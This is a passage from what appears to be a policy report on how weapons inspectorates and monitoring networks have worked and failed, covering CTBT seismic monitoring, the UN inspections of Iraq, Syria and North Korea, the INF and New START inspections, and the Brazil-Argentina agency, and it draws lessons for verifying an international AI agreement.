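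Outside events can stop the work even when the government is willing. Syria's ambassador to the UN complained in September that Israeli attacks had forced inspection visits to be cancelled and had at times completely halted the destruction of weapons. Inspectors have sometimes found ways to work around danger when the host cooperates. In Libya in 2018, they could not travel to a former storage site, so the OPCW trained four Libyans to collect soil samples there while inspectors watched by live video.

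### A test-ban organisation without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 also sets one rule for everyone, forbidding any nuclear explosion, however small. It has never taken effect, because it must first be ratified by all 44 states it names, which took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Several negotiating governments wanted this condition so that no state able to build a bomb could stay outside while the rest gave up testing.

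Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. India objected to this requirement from the start because it put pressure on India to accept a treaty it had rejected.

A treaty that many states must ratify before it takes effect is likely to fail even if each state is fairly willing. If nine states each had an independent 80% chance of ratifying within a decade, the chance that all nine would do so would be 13%, compared with 64% for two states. Real decisions are not independent, since China has little reason to ratify before the United States does. But an AI treaty that required ratification by every state with a large data centre would run the same risk.

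In November 1996, the states that signed the treaty set up a Preparatory Commission in Vienna to build the monitoring system without waiting for the treaty to take effect. The Commission was meant to be temporary but has now done this work for three decades, with its own staff and a budget of roughly $130 million a year. The plan includes 337 facilities in 89 countries, and about nine in ten of the facilities are running. Some record vibrations in the ground, others detect sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air, and the rest collect radioactive particles and gases.

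The stations send their data to Vienna, where computers combine the signals to work out when, where and how strongly something shook the ground. Analysts then check the results. Every state that has signed the treaty, whatever its size, can obtain the raw data and the analysis. Each government draws its own conclusion, and the Commission does not declare anyone guilty.

A host gives up much less under this arrangement than it would in an inspection. A seismometer in Australia can detect a test in Asia without revealing anything about Australia's defences. Members have therefore been willing to pay for the network and host its stations, even though some have never accepted the treaty's full obligations.

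### From a tremor in North Korea to shared evidence

On 12 February 2013, North Korea exploded a nuclear device under a mountain. It had not signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and hosted no monitoring stations, but 94 seismic stations elsewhere detected the tremor. The treaty's Preparatory Commission sent governments its first automatic estimates of the time, place and magnitude in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test.

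Seismologists could tell that this was probably an explosion because explosions and earthquakes shake the ground differently. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, while in an earthquake two masses of rock slide past each other. As a result, an explosion usually produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake whose waves through the Earth's interior are equally strong.

To estimate the size of the explosion, seismologists use a formula such as

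m = a + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y,

where m is the magnitude and Y is the explosive power in thousands of tonnes of TNT. The value of a depends on the rock and the depth. The Commission measured a magnitude of 4.9. If a is 4.45, a common value for hard rock, that gives about 4,000 tonnes, but if a is 4.1 it gives nearly 12,000. A government with the same data but better knowledge of the mountain could make a much better estimate.

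The tremor could not prove that the explosion was nuclear, because enough conventional explosives would also shake the ground. Proof had to come from radioactive gas, and none was detected until 55 days after the test, when a station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 km away, picked up two forms of xenon that nuclear fission produces. Half of any xenon-133 decays in about five days, and half of any xenon-131m in about twelve, so the proportion of xenon-131m rises as the gas ages. The mixture at Takasaki indicated fission more than fifty days earlier, consistent with the date of the test.

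Such confirmation depends partly on luck. The network detected no radioactive gas from North Korea's 2009 test, probably because the rock kept the gas underground.

### What shared data can do for states without sensors

Without the network, most governments would have to take the word of a few countries with good seismic stations and intelligence services. Now a government with neither can download the recordings and have its own scientists study them. The Commission trains those scientists and supplies free analysis software. It also shares data with tsunami warning centres, which gives poorer coastal states a reason to take part even if they seldom worry about nuclear tests.

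States with the same access to the data are not equally able to judge them. A country with two trained seismologists can check whether an event took place, but it may struggle to settle a dispute between experts from larger countries. It also depends on the countries that host monitoring stations to keep sending data. In August 2019, after an accident during a Russian weapons test released radiation near the White Sea, several Russian monitoring stations stopped sending data. A Russian official said that sharing such data was voluntary.

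The biggest gap is on-site inspection. The Commission rehearsed one in Jordan in 2014, but it has no right to inspect the site of a suspected test until the treaty takes effect. Inspectors could then search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for leaking gas, small aftershocks and signs of drilling. At least 30 of the 51 members of the executive council would have to approve each inspection, whereas a challenge inspection for chemical weapons goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it.

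This hardly mattered for the six North Korean tests, because North Korea announced each of them. It matters more when a state denies a small explosion. The network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and in many places much smaller ones, but a country could learn something useful about its weapons from a test too weak for it to detect.

### Russia, the United States and the return of testing

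The leading nuclear powers have moved further from the treaty. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and when Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, President Vladimir Putin said this only put Russia in the same position as the United States. Russia remains a signatory, hosts monitoring stations and has said it will not test unless the United States does.

In October 2025, Donald Trump announced that he had ordered American nuclear testing to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin then told his officials to draft proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests.

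In February 2026, the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denied. The Commission found that its network had recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart that day, but they were far too weak for the Commission to determine their cause from its data alone. Any government could look at the same recordings. To find out whether the accusation was true, a government would have needed American intelligence or inspectors at the site, and the Commission had no power to send inspectors.

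## Inspections authorised by the UN Security Council: Iraq, Syria and North Korea

The UN Security Council can order a country to admit inspectors even if no treaty gives them the right to enter. When the Council acts under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace, its decisions bind every state. It can then set up an inspectorate, choose its powers and later abolish it without the inspected country's consent. Any of the Council's five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto these decisions.

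The United States and China can each veto a Security Council decision to authorise inspections, so the Council could never impose AI inspectors on either of them. It could impose them on other states, as it imposed weapons inspectors on Iraq in 1991. It has also asked investigators to identify who used chemical weapons in Syria and appointed experts to look for breaches of sanctions on North Korea. In each case the permanent members agreed at the start but later disagreed.

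### How a mandate ends

If the Security Council gives an inspectorate's mandate an expiry date, any permanent member can make it lapse by vetoing its renewal. An open-ended mandate continues until the Council votes to stop it, so any permanent member can keep it going by using what international lawyers call the reverse veto.

If each permanent member has an independent 5% chance of vetoing each annual renewal, a body has only about an 8% chance of surviving ten votes. If its mandate is open-ended, closing it requires all five to agree. Even if each member were as likely as not to accept closure in any given year, all five would agree in only one year out of 32 on average. The body would then have about a 73% chance of lasting ten years, despite much weaker support from the members than in the first case. Real governments don't decide at random, and one that supported a renewal last year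 will usually do so again, which is consistent with the North Korea panel being renewed fourteen times before a renewal failed.

| Body | Mandate | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| UN Special Commission, Iraq (1991–1999) | Open-ended | Iraq shut it out in 1998, and the Council replaced it a year later |
| Its successor, UNMOVIC (1999–2007) | Open-ended | Inspectors left before the 2003 war, and the Council closed it four years later |
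| Joint investigation, Syria (2015–2017) | One year at a time | Russia vetoed its renewal |
| Panel of Experts, North Korea (2009–2024) | About one year at a time | Russia vetoed its renewal |

Both bodies with open-ended mandates lost access to Iraq at least a year before the Council dissolved them. The mandates kept them legally in existence but could not secure access for their inspectors.

### What the first inspectors found in Iraq

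The Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire that ended the Gulf War. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range of more than 150 km. The UN Special Commission handled the disarmament of these weapons, while the International Atomic Energy Agency dealt with the nuclear programme. According to the United Nations, inspectors could go anywhere without notice, copy any document, interview officials, fly over the country, send samples abroad and install equipment wherever they chose. Iraq had no right to cover equipment or limit inspectors to a few buildings, which states can do under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

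The commission cost $25 million to $30 million a year in cash, mostly from frozen Iraqi assets and later from oil sales. Governments also lent it aircraft, equipment and experts worth about twice as much, so it depended on them for roughly two-thirds of its resources. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led it until 1997, said in *Shifting Priorities* (Scoblic and Rice, 2000) that it borrowed staff to avoid creating a permanent bureaucracy.

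UNSCOM inspectors supervised the destruction of 48 operational long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical warfare agent and Iraq's main biological weapons plant, according to the United Nations' *UNSCOM Main Achievements* (1998). But Iraq had declared nearly all the weapons they destroyed, as Hans Blix, the head of UNSCOM's successor, told the UN Security Council at its *4768th meeting* (2003). Most of that destruction took place before 1994. The main exception to Iraq's declarations was its biological weapons programme, which it denied having until UNSCOM uncovered it in 1995. After that, inspectors mostly destroyed equipment and factories and pieced together what Iraq had once made. They found hardly any more weapons, and could not tell whether Iraq had hidden those still unaccounted for or, as it claimed, had secretly destroyed them in 1991.

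The commission also monitored more than 300 factories and research centres, many of which had legitimate uses. From 1996, both Iraq and the exporting country had to report any sale of goods that could help make banned weapons. Inspectors could compare the two reports and check the goods on arrival. A similar rule for AI chips would let a verification body detect shipments that a seller reported but the buyer did not.

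Ekéus recalled that this routine monitoring caused few confrontations with Iraq. Trouble came when inspectors searched for things Iraq had not declared. A state may therefore accept cameras in its known data centres for years and still refuse searches for hidden ones.

### Spying under the UN flag

At first, inspectors had to drive to the monitored sites to collect video tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, the commission began sending the images to Baghdad by radio. Gellman (1999) later reported in The Washington Post that the American technicians who built the relay stations were intelligence operatives. They had hidden antennas in the stations to intercept ordinary messages that passed between Iraqi commanders and their troops and had little to do with banned weapons. The CIA told the commission's American deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, about the eavesdropping but did not tell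 the chairman, according to Gellman's sources.

Gellman relied on unnamed officials and documents describing the secret operation. Ekéus told Gellman he did not believe the story, because Iraqi agents were always taking the relay stations apart and would have noticed anything odd. The State Department would neither confirm nor deny it. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, the White House acknowledged gathering intelligence but insisted that all of it was meant to help the commission.

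Washington did confirm another operation, in which it installed equipment at the commission's request to intercept the coded radio messages of Iraq's security services, which were helping to hide weapons and protected Saddam Hussein. The United States gave the commission whatever concerned banned weapons and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* (1999). Newspapers reported that the information had helped the United States choose targets for air strikes on Iraq in December 1998. If so, Iraq had good reason to see the inspectors as a military threat, even if Gellman's sources were wrong about the antennas.

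The inspectors' accounts conflict. Scott Ritter, an American former inspector, claimed that the United States took over the commission's eavesdropping in spring 1998, according to an article republished by Global Policy Forum. Richard Butler, the Australian who succeeded Ekéus, told Scoblic (1999), in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, that he had reduced the use of intelligence help that year. But Butler also said he knew that both Americans and staff from other countries were leaking reports to their home governments.

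American officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk to the inspectorate, which their government had helped to create, and thought discovery unlikely. The country that spies also gets all the intelligence but bears only part of the damage if it is exposed. Suppose an inspectorate is worth 10 to each of its ten members, spying through it is worth 3 to one of them, and there is a 10% chance that exposure will destroy it. The spying member expects to gain 3 and lose 1, so it goes ahead, although the ten members together expect to lose 10.

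An AI body would create the same temptation if one member supplied the sensors inside everyone's data centres. Members could reduce the risk by having engineers from several countries build the equipment and letting the host examine it before installation. Ekéus's objection suggests such checks might work. But Iraq's agents had full access to the stations and apparently found no antennas, so either there were none or the agents missed them.

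### Why the commission ended

The reports of spying appeared too late to explain the loss of access. Iraq had banned new inspections in August 1998 and monitoring at the end of October, and staff left just before the American and British air strikes in December. Most of the reports came in the following three months. But Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made it much harder for other governments to defend the inspectors.

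Economic sanctions had kept Iraq cooperating, at least in part, for most of the 1990s. The Council had promised to lift its oil embargo once Iraq disarmed, but the embargo had no end date, so the United States could keep it in place by vetoing any resolution to lift it. In 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. Iraq therefore had reason to doubt that full cooperation would end the sanctions.

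Russia, France and China increasingly wanted to lift sanctions and rely on monitoring, while the United States and Britain insisted that Iraq disarm first. Butler told Scoblic that his commission had lost the Council's political support, partly because Russia, China and France were uncomfortable with a world led by one superpower. As the commission's chairman, he had an interest in blaming the Council, but the Council's voting supports his account. In December 1999, it voted 11 to none to replace the commission, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *A Year After US-UK Bombing of Iraq, Security Council Adopts New Resolution* (1999).

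### A more independent successor

The new body was the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, or UNMOVIC. Under its organisational plan (United Nations, 2000), the UN would employ most of the staff itself, and Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN employees to take instructions from any government. Governments could lend experts free of charge only in special circumstances and with the chairman's approval. Blix also insisted that governments should give intelligence to the inspectors but receive none in return.

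This independence left the inspectorate with less experience, because staff on government contracts had to apply for the new posts and about two-thirds of the old commission's professional staff had already left. It also had to train new people while it waited for Iraq to let it in, which Iraq did in November 2002 under the threat of an American invasion. By the end of February 2003, UNMOVIC had 202 staff from 60 countries in Iraq, 84 of them inspectors, according to the United Nations' *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). It still relied on an American U-2 and a French Mirage for aerial photographs, and on about a dozen countries for intelligence.

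In less than four months, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found no evidence that Iraq had resumed making weapons of mass destruction, but it did find a few empty chemical warheads and concluded that the Al Samoud 2 missile could fly farther than allowed. Inspectors were still supervising the destruction of those missiles when they left on 18 March, the day before the war began.

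The inspectors had been unable to establish what happened to all of Iraq's old weapons. In January 2003, Blix told the Council that, judging by an Iraqi air force document, 6,500 chemical bombs were unaccounted for. The US government treated such gaps as signs of hidden weapons, but Blix later warned that the missing weapons might no longer exist. After the invasion, an American-led search with full access to the country found no significant stockpile.

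UNMOVIC was therefore largely right about Iraq, but its findings did not prevent the war. It is also hard to tell from its record whether employing its own staff prevented spying. No similar scandal followed, but its inspectors spent only a few months in the country.

The United States and Britain wanted to close UNMOVIC soon after the invasion, but Russia and others resisted, according to Arms Control Today. Its mandate had no end date, so it remained in existence, with no inspectors in Iraq, until June 2007. The Council then voted 14 to 0 to close it, with Russia abstaining because the inspectors had never certified that Iraq had disarmed, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors' Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007).

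### Naming the attackers in Syria

In August 2015, the Council unanimously set up a joint investigation with the OPCW to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Russia voted for it despite being President Assad's most powerful ally. The Council gave the investigation a one-year mandate and renewed it once.

The investigators blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and Islamic State for two. The most disputed attack was at Khan Shaykhun, where the nerve agent sarin killed more than 80 people in April 2017. Laboratories found that impurities in samples from the town matched those in a sarin ingredient from Syria's declared stockpile. Images of the crater also suggested that the sarin came from an aerial bomb.

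Russia rejected the finding. The team had not visited the town, which it judged too dangerous, and had taken no samples when it visited the airbase from which the aircraft had allegedly flown. Some hospital records gave admission times earlier than the attack. These were real weaknesses, and samples from the airbase might have resolved much of the dispute. But the matching impurities were strong evidence against the government, and that evidence did not depend on a visit to the town.

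Between 24 October and 17 November 2017, Russia vetoed three proposals to extend the mandate. It cast the first veto two days before the investigators reported on Khan Shaykhun, and said the Council should read the report before deciding. The last proposal would have added only thirty days, and twelve of the fifteen members voted for it. Russia supported a rival text that would have continued the investigation but set aside the Khan Shaykhun finding. That text won four votes, and the mandate expired. The following year, OPCW members, none of whom had a veto, voted to have the organisation's own staff name attackers.

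An open-ended mandate would have prevented Russia from ending the investigation alone. But Russia might never have accepted one in 2015, when nobody knew whom the investigators would blame. A temporary mandate makes it easier for a state to agree to an investigation that could embarrass an ally, but it also lets that state end the investigation if that happens.

### From a UN panel to a group of allies

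In 2009, the Council created a panel of experts to monitor its sanctions on North Korea. The panel eventually had eight experts, including one from each permanent member of the Council, one from Japan and one from South Korea. They could not enter North Korea, so they relied on information from governments, satellite images, shipping records and visits to other countries. In 2013, for example, Panama stopped a North Korean ship carrying Cuban weapons under sacks of sugar, and the panel went there to examine the cargo.

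The panel needed the cooperation of states that might be breaking the sanctions themselves. In 2018, the United States accused Russia of pressing its experts to change a report that described Russian violations. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it began buying North Korean shells and missiles, and the panel started investigating those sales.

On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Thirteen Council members voted for renewal and China abstained. Russia argued that the panel had become a tool of Western governments and that the Council should review the sanctions every year. Russia also had an interest in ending the panel's work, because the sanctions ban all North Korean arms exports, including any to Russia. In April, days before the panel's mandate expired, three UN sanctions monitors reported that debris found in the Ukrainian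 city of Kharkiv came from a North Korean missile.

The sanctions themselves have no expiry date, so Russia could not end them with a veto. They still bind every state, but the UN no longer has independent experts to report who is breaking them. In October 2024, eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to do that reporting outside the UN.

| | UN Panel of Experts | Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team |
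|---|---|---|
| Access | None to North Korea; a Council mandate to seek information from every state | None to North Korea; mostly information from its own members |
| Membership | Experts from rival powers, including Russia and China | The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight of their allies and partners |
| Reporting | Regular reports to the Council, where members could delay publication | Published reports on chosen subjects, which Russia and China cannot block |
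| Acceptance | Official UN standing, though Russia and China disputed some findings | Russia, China and North Korea reject it |

The new team can report more frankly than the UN panel could. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia and estimated that Russia had received up to nine million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition in 2024. The panel would have struggled to publish that report without opposition. The team's second report, in October 2025, covered North Korean cybercrime.

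But every member of the team supports the sanctions, and none is from Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia. A government in those regions that doubts a finding cannot point to a Russian or Chinese expert who helped examine the evidence. If Washington and its allies ran a similar monitoring group for AI, they could share satellite images and chip sales records with each other, but they would have much more trouble convincing a state that bought its chips from China of their findings.

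### Misuse and loss of interest

The United States valued the first inspection commission, UNSCOM, partly for what it revealed about the Iraqi military. That would have given even a government that meant to disarm a reason to keep inspectors out. The staffing rules of UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, addressed this danger by making inspectors answer to the UN.

Those rules could not have kept the Syrian investigation or the North Korea panel going. Russia had helped to create both, but later had more to lose than to gain from their findings, because the investigators blamed its ally, Syria, and the panel exposed its arms supplier, North Korea. More impartial inspectors would still have reached conclusions that Russia did not want. An open-ended mandate would help in such cases, but it would not make a state read the findings or act on them.

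The remedies can also conflict. If a powerful member secretly exploits an inspectorate with an open-ended mandate, it can veto the other members' attempts to close it. An expiry date lets the others demand reforms before they renew the mandate, but it also lets a single state end inspections by vetoing the renewal. The members of an AI body could avoid both problems by making its mandate permanent and appointing its head and senior inspectors for fixed terms. A single state could then delay an appointment but could not end inspections.

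### Whether these bodies were meant to last

The Council created these bodies for particular emergencies, which limits what they show about durability. UNMOVIC's closure in 2007 was reasonable, since Saddam Hussein's government had fallen and Iraq had no significant stockpile left. The Syrian investigation was also supposed to end once it had answered specific questions.

But a temporary body can still fail if it ends before its task is finished. When Russia closed the Syrian investigation, many reported attacks remained unexplained. The North Korea panel stopped work while the sanctions it monitored were still in force. The first Iraq commission's original mandate included long-term monitoring to prevent rearmament, with no end date, but its work stopped after less than eight years because Iraq shut it out.

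Temporary bodies also lose expertise that takes years to replace. According to UN News' *Iraq*, UNMOVIC had a roster of 350 experts from more than 50 countries, whom it had trained in biological weapons, chemical weapons and missiles. In its final report, UNMOVIC urged governments to find a way to preserve these experts' experience. The Council closed the commission without creating a successor, and biological weapons still have no international inspectorate.

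## Inspections between two rivals: the United States and Russia, Brazil and Argentina

The Security Council could send inspectors to Iraq because Iraq had lost a war. Nobody could order inspectors into the United States or the Soviet Union, so the two countries inspected each other. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) found that bilateral treaties rely on this kind of party-on-party inspection 95% of the time. Brazil and Argentina chose a rarer arrangement, a joint agency with staff from both countries, which has inspected their nuclear plants since 1992. American and Russian inspectors last visited each other's missile bases in 2020, and the treaty that gave them the right to do so expired in February 2026.

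### Counting missiles and warheads

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and sites, then sent teams to check the other's list on site. By May 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

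After that, inspectors had to make sure the missiles did not come back. Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year at first, then 15, and finally 10. Each country also kept up to thirty inspectors beside a missile plant in the other, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, to check what left it. Over thirteen years the Americans carried out 851 inspections and the Soviet Union and its successors 540, according to the U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). The Americans had more to inspect, because the Soviet Union had declared 133 sites and the United States 31.

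Governments, not inspectors, decided whether anyone had broken the treaty. In National Academies Press' *Challenges for the 1990s*, an official of the American inspection agency explains that he recorded his findings and sent them to Washington, which judged compliance. The two governments could take disputes to a joint commission, where neither could outvote the other.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. These weapons stayed in service, so inspectors had to count them without learning too much else about them. The two governments exchanged detailed figures twice a year and notified each other whenever a missile moved or changed status. Every missile had its own identifying number. Russia also gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left Votkinsk, which helped American satellites track it,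 according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

Ten of each side's 18 yearly inspections could take place at bases with deployed weapons. The host declared how many warheads each missile at the base carried, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads as long as inspectors could still count them. If one missile in ten carried more than its declared number, a year's ten random picks would have a 65% chance of finding at least one, and the chance over three years would be 96%. Inspectors would probably miss extra warheads on three or four missiles out of several hundred, but so few would hardly change the military balance.

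| | INF Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers |
| Short-notice inspections allowed to each side | 20 a year, later 15, then 10 | 18 a year |
| Inspections of all kinds, both sides together | 1,391 | 328 |
| Years with inspections | 1988–2001 | 2011–2020 |
| Forum for disputes | Special Verification Commission | Bilateral Consultative Commission |
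| End of the treaty | US withdrawal, 2019 | Expiry, 2026 |

### What reciprocity could enforce

Neither treaty relied on a court or an outside inspectorate. Each government admitted the other's inspectors partly because its own would otherwise lose access. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's acting arms control chief, said that when Russia announced an inspection, the Americans would announce one about a day later (Air & Space Forces Magazine). Reciprocity also applied to how each side treated the other's inspectors living at its missile plant, which the two sides discussed at length in the first weeks at Votkinsk, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*.

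Inspections under New START seem to have worked well for nine years. The two sides could make 36 a year between them. By February 2018, after seven years, they had made 252, according to the Arms Control Association, which is seven times 36. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* (2020) gives a final count of 328, which equals nine full years plus the four inspections made in early 2020. Both sides therefore seem to have used every visit they were allowed, even after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and the United States imposed sanctions.

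A small model shows when reciprocity stops working. As in the earlier game, k is the yearly cost of being inspected and δ the weight on next year. Let v be what a state gains each year from inspecting its rival. If it always admits inspectors, it gets (v − k)/(1 − δ). If it refuses after its own inspectors have made this year's visits, it gets v once and nothing afterwards, because its rival then refuses too. Admitting them is better as long as

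δv ≥ k.

With v = 5 and δ = 0.9, a state would accept an inspection burden of up to 4.5. The threat to shut out a rival's inspectors therefore deters the rival only to the extent that it values sending them. Russia probably had less to lose from being shut out than the United States did, because American budgets and congressional hearings reveal a good deal about American forces, while Russia publishes far less about its own.

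### How the INF Treaty broke down

The INF ban had no end date, but its inspections were time-limited and stopped in May 2001. Both governments celebrated when they ended, and the American representative on the treaty's commission praised a system of "unparalleled intrusiveness" (Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001)). In 2012 the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency still credited the inspections with "growing trust" between the two countries, according to The Moscow Times (2012).

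A year later, American officials began asking Russia about a ground-launched cruise missile they believed it had tested beyond 500 km. Russia denied this and accused the United States of building missile-defence launchers in Romania that could fire banned cruise missiles. The commission met in 2016 and 2017 without settling either complaint. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launch tube and said the missile's range was 480 km, but nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at its tube. The United States left the treaty that August.

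The public evidence was thin because Washington kept most of its intelligence secret. Its NATO allies, who saw more of it, backed the accusation. If the accusation was right, the old inspections would probably have missed the missile even if they had continued, because inspectors visited only declared sites and the plants that had made the earlier missiles. American intelligence found it without inspections. Another reason for the United States to leave was that China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the banned ranges.

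### How New START ended

The pandemic stopped New START inspections in March 2020. The rest of the system kept running, and in April 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, new warhead totals came out as usual (Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*). That August, Russia banned American inspections, citing reciprocity. It complained that Western restrictions on visas and flights kept its own inspectors from reaching American bases. In November it called off a meeting of the treaty's commission.

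Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. He said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies sought its defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Ukrainian drones had struck a Russian bomber base two months earlier, and Putin accused the West of helping. In the model, the war had raised k. The United States responded in kind by withholding its data and later its notifications, and by revoking Russian inspectors' visas. Russia did not return, as one would expect if it no longer placed much value on what it was losing.

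Russia still promised to keep to the limits. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department expressed high confidence that Russia did not greatly exceed them in 2024, but said Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of the year. The department could not be sure without Russia's figures and a chance to count warheads.

In September 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's limits for one more year after the treaty expired. The United States never formally answered, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026. The next day, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, said that extending it would not have benefited the United States. He pointed to China's growing arsenal and to Russia's shorter-range weapons, which the treaty did not cover (Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026)). China has at least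 600 warheads, compared with roughly 4,000 each for the United States and Russia, and refuses to join negotiations at this stage.

*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months. Asked whether the two countries had agreed to keep to New START's terms during talks, the White House spokeswoman replied "Not to my knowledge" (Tandon, 2026, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*).

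On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) sets no limits and provides for no inspections. A day later, Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds for saying that nuclear arms control talks would resume (RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям*, 2026).

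### Whether the technique or the will failed first

New START's verification methods still worked when the United States and Russia stopped using them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the treaty's inspections and data exchanges had not publicly revealed any violations. Russia turned against being inspected in 2022 but still said it wanted the treaty's limits. By 2026 the United States no longer wanted those limits, at least without China.

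The two sides had one technical dispute that they never resolved. The United States had converted 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 bombers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons, and stopped counting them toward the treaty limit. Russia argued that the conversions did not justify excluding them and that the United States was about a hundred over the limit, according to *The New START Treaty* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Russia raised the complaint in 2018 but continued inspections for two more years, so the dispute alone did not end its cooperation.

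The INF Treaty is harder to judge because its inspections ended more than a decade before the dispute began. Those inspections could have missed a new type of missile, but the United States detected the suspected breach without them and spent about six years trying to get Russia to acknowledge it. More inspectors would not have helped unless Russia had let them see the missile in flight.

### From presidential visits to a joint agency

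Brazil and Argentina were rivals for influence in South America, and in the 1970s both had military governments and nuclear programmes partly outside international inspection. Neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both thought unfair. Both secretly learned to enrich uranium, and each had reason to wonder what the other planned to use it for.

Argentina and Brazil came to trust each other in small steps. In 1979 they settled a long dispute over dams on the Paraná river, and the next year they signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. Argentina told Brazil's president about its enrichment plant before announcing it in 1983, and Brazil did the same for Argentina in 1987. That year Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, showed Brazil's president, José Sarney, around the plant at Pilcaniyeu, and in 1988 Sarney received him at Brazil's enrichment centre. The tours did not allow detailed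 verification, but they made it harder for officials in either country to argue that the plants were too secret for foreigners to enter.

In 1990 Brazil's new president, Fernando Collor, closed a deep shaft in the Amazon that the air force seemed to have dug for a nuclear test. Brazil and Argentina then agreed on a common system of accounting for nuclear material. In July 1991 they signed a treaty that confined their nuclear programmes to peaceful uses and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro.

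ABACC has a four-member commission, two from each country, and a small permanent staff. The post of secretary alternates between a Brazilian and an Argentine. Most inspectors work for nuclear institutions at home and serve ABACC when it calls on them. They inspect plants in the other country, so each country's experts see the other's material firsthand. They report to ABACC rather than to their own government.

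Outsiders might worry that two friendly neighbours would overlook each other's violations. A second agreement, signed in December 1991 and in force since 1994, therefore brought in the International Atomic Energy Agency. The two agencies share equipment and usually inspect together, but each must reach its own conclusion, so a cover-up would have to deceive inspectors who belong to neither country.

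### The screens at Resende

The most serious test of this system came in 2004, when Brazil was about to start a commercial enrichment plant at Resende. Brazil's navy had developed the centrifuges, and Brazil put panels around them to block inspectors' view. It said it was protecting a valuable design. Some American critics suspected it was hiding foreign technology, and the International Atomic Energy Agency wanted a better view.

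Inspectors can learn a lot without seeing a centrifuge, because the uranium that goes in has to come out. If F kilograms of uranium enter, and P kilograms of enriched product and W kilograms of waste leave, then

F × f = P × p + W × w,

where f, p and w are the shares of uranium-235 in each. From 1,000 kg of natural uranium, at 0.711%, a plant can make about 111 kg at 4% and leave 889 kg of waste at 0.3%. If the operator secretly removed 10 kg of the product, nearly 6% of the uranium-235 would be missing.

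An operator could get around this check by feeding in undeclared uranium and drawing off the product through a hidden pipe. Inspectors therefore needed to see the pipes and valves around the centrifuges more than the centrifuges themselves. Under the late 2004 settlement, Brazil kept the centrifuges covered but gave inspectors a better view of the equipment connected to them. The plant opened in 2006.

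The settlement was easier to reach because few governments thought Brazil wanted a bomb, and the United States said publicly that Brazil did not want one. An AI developer could similarly hide its code while inspectors checked its chips, power supply and network cables. But inspectors would learn less about a training run from these checks than they learn about enrichment from the flow of uranium.

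### Why only one arrangement lasted

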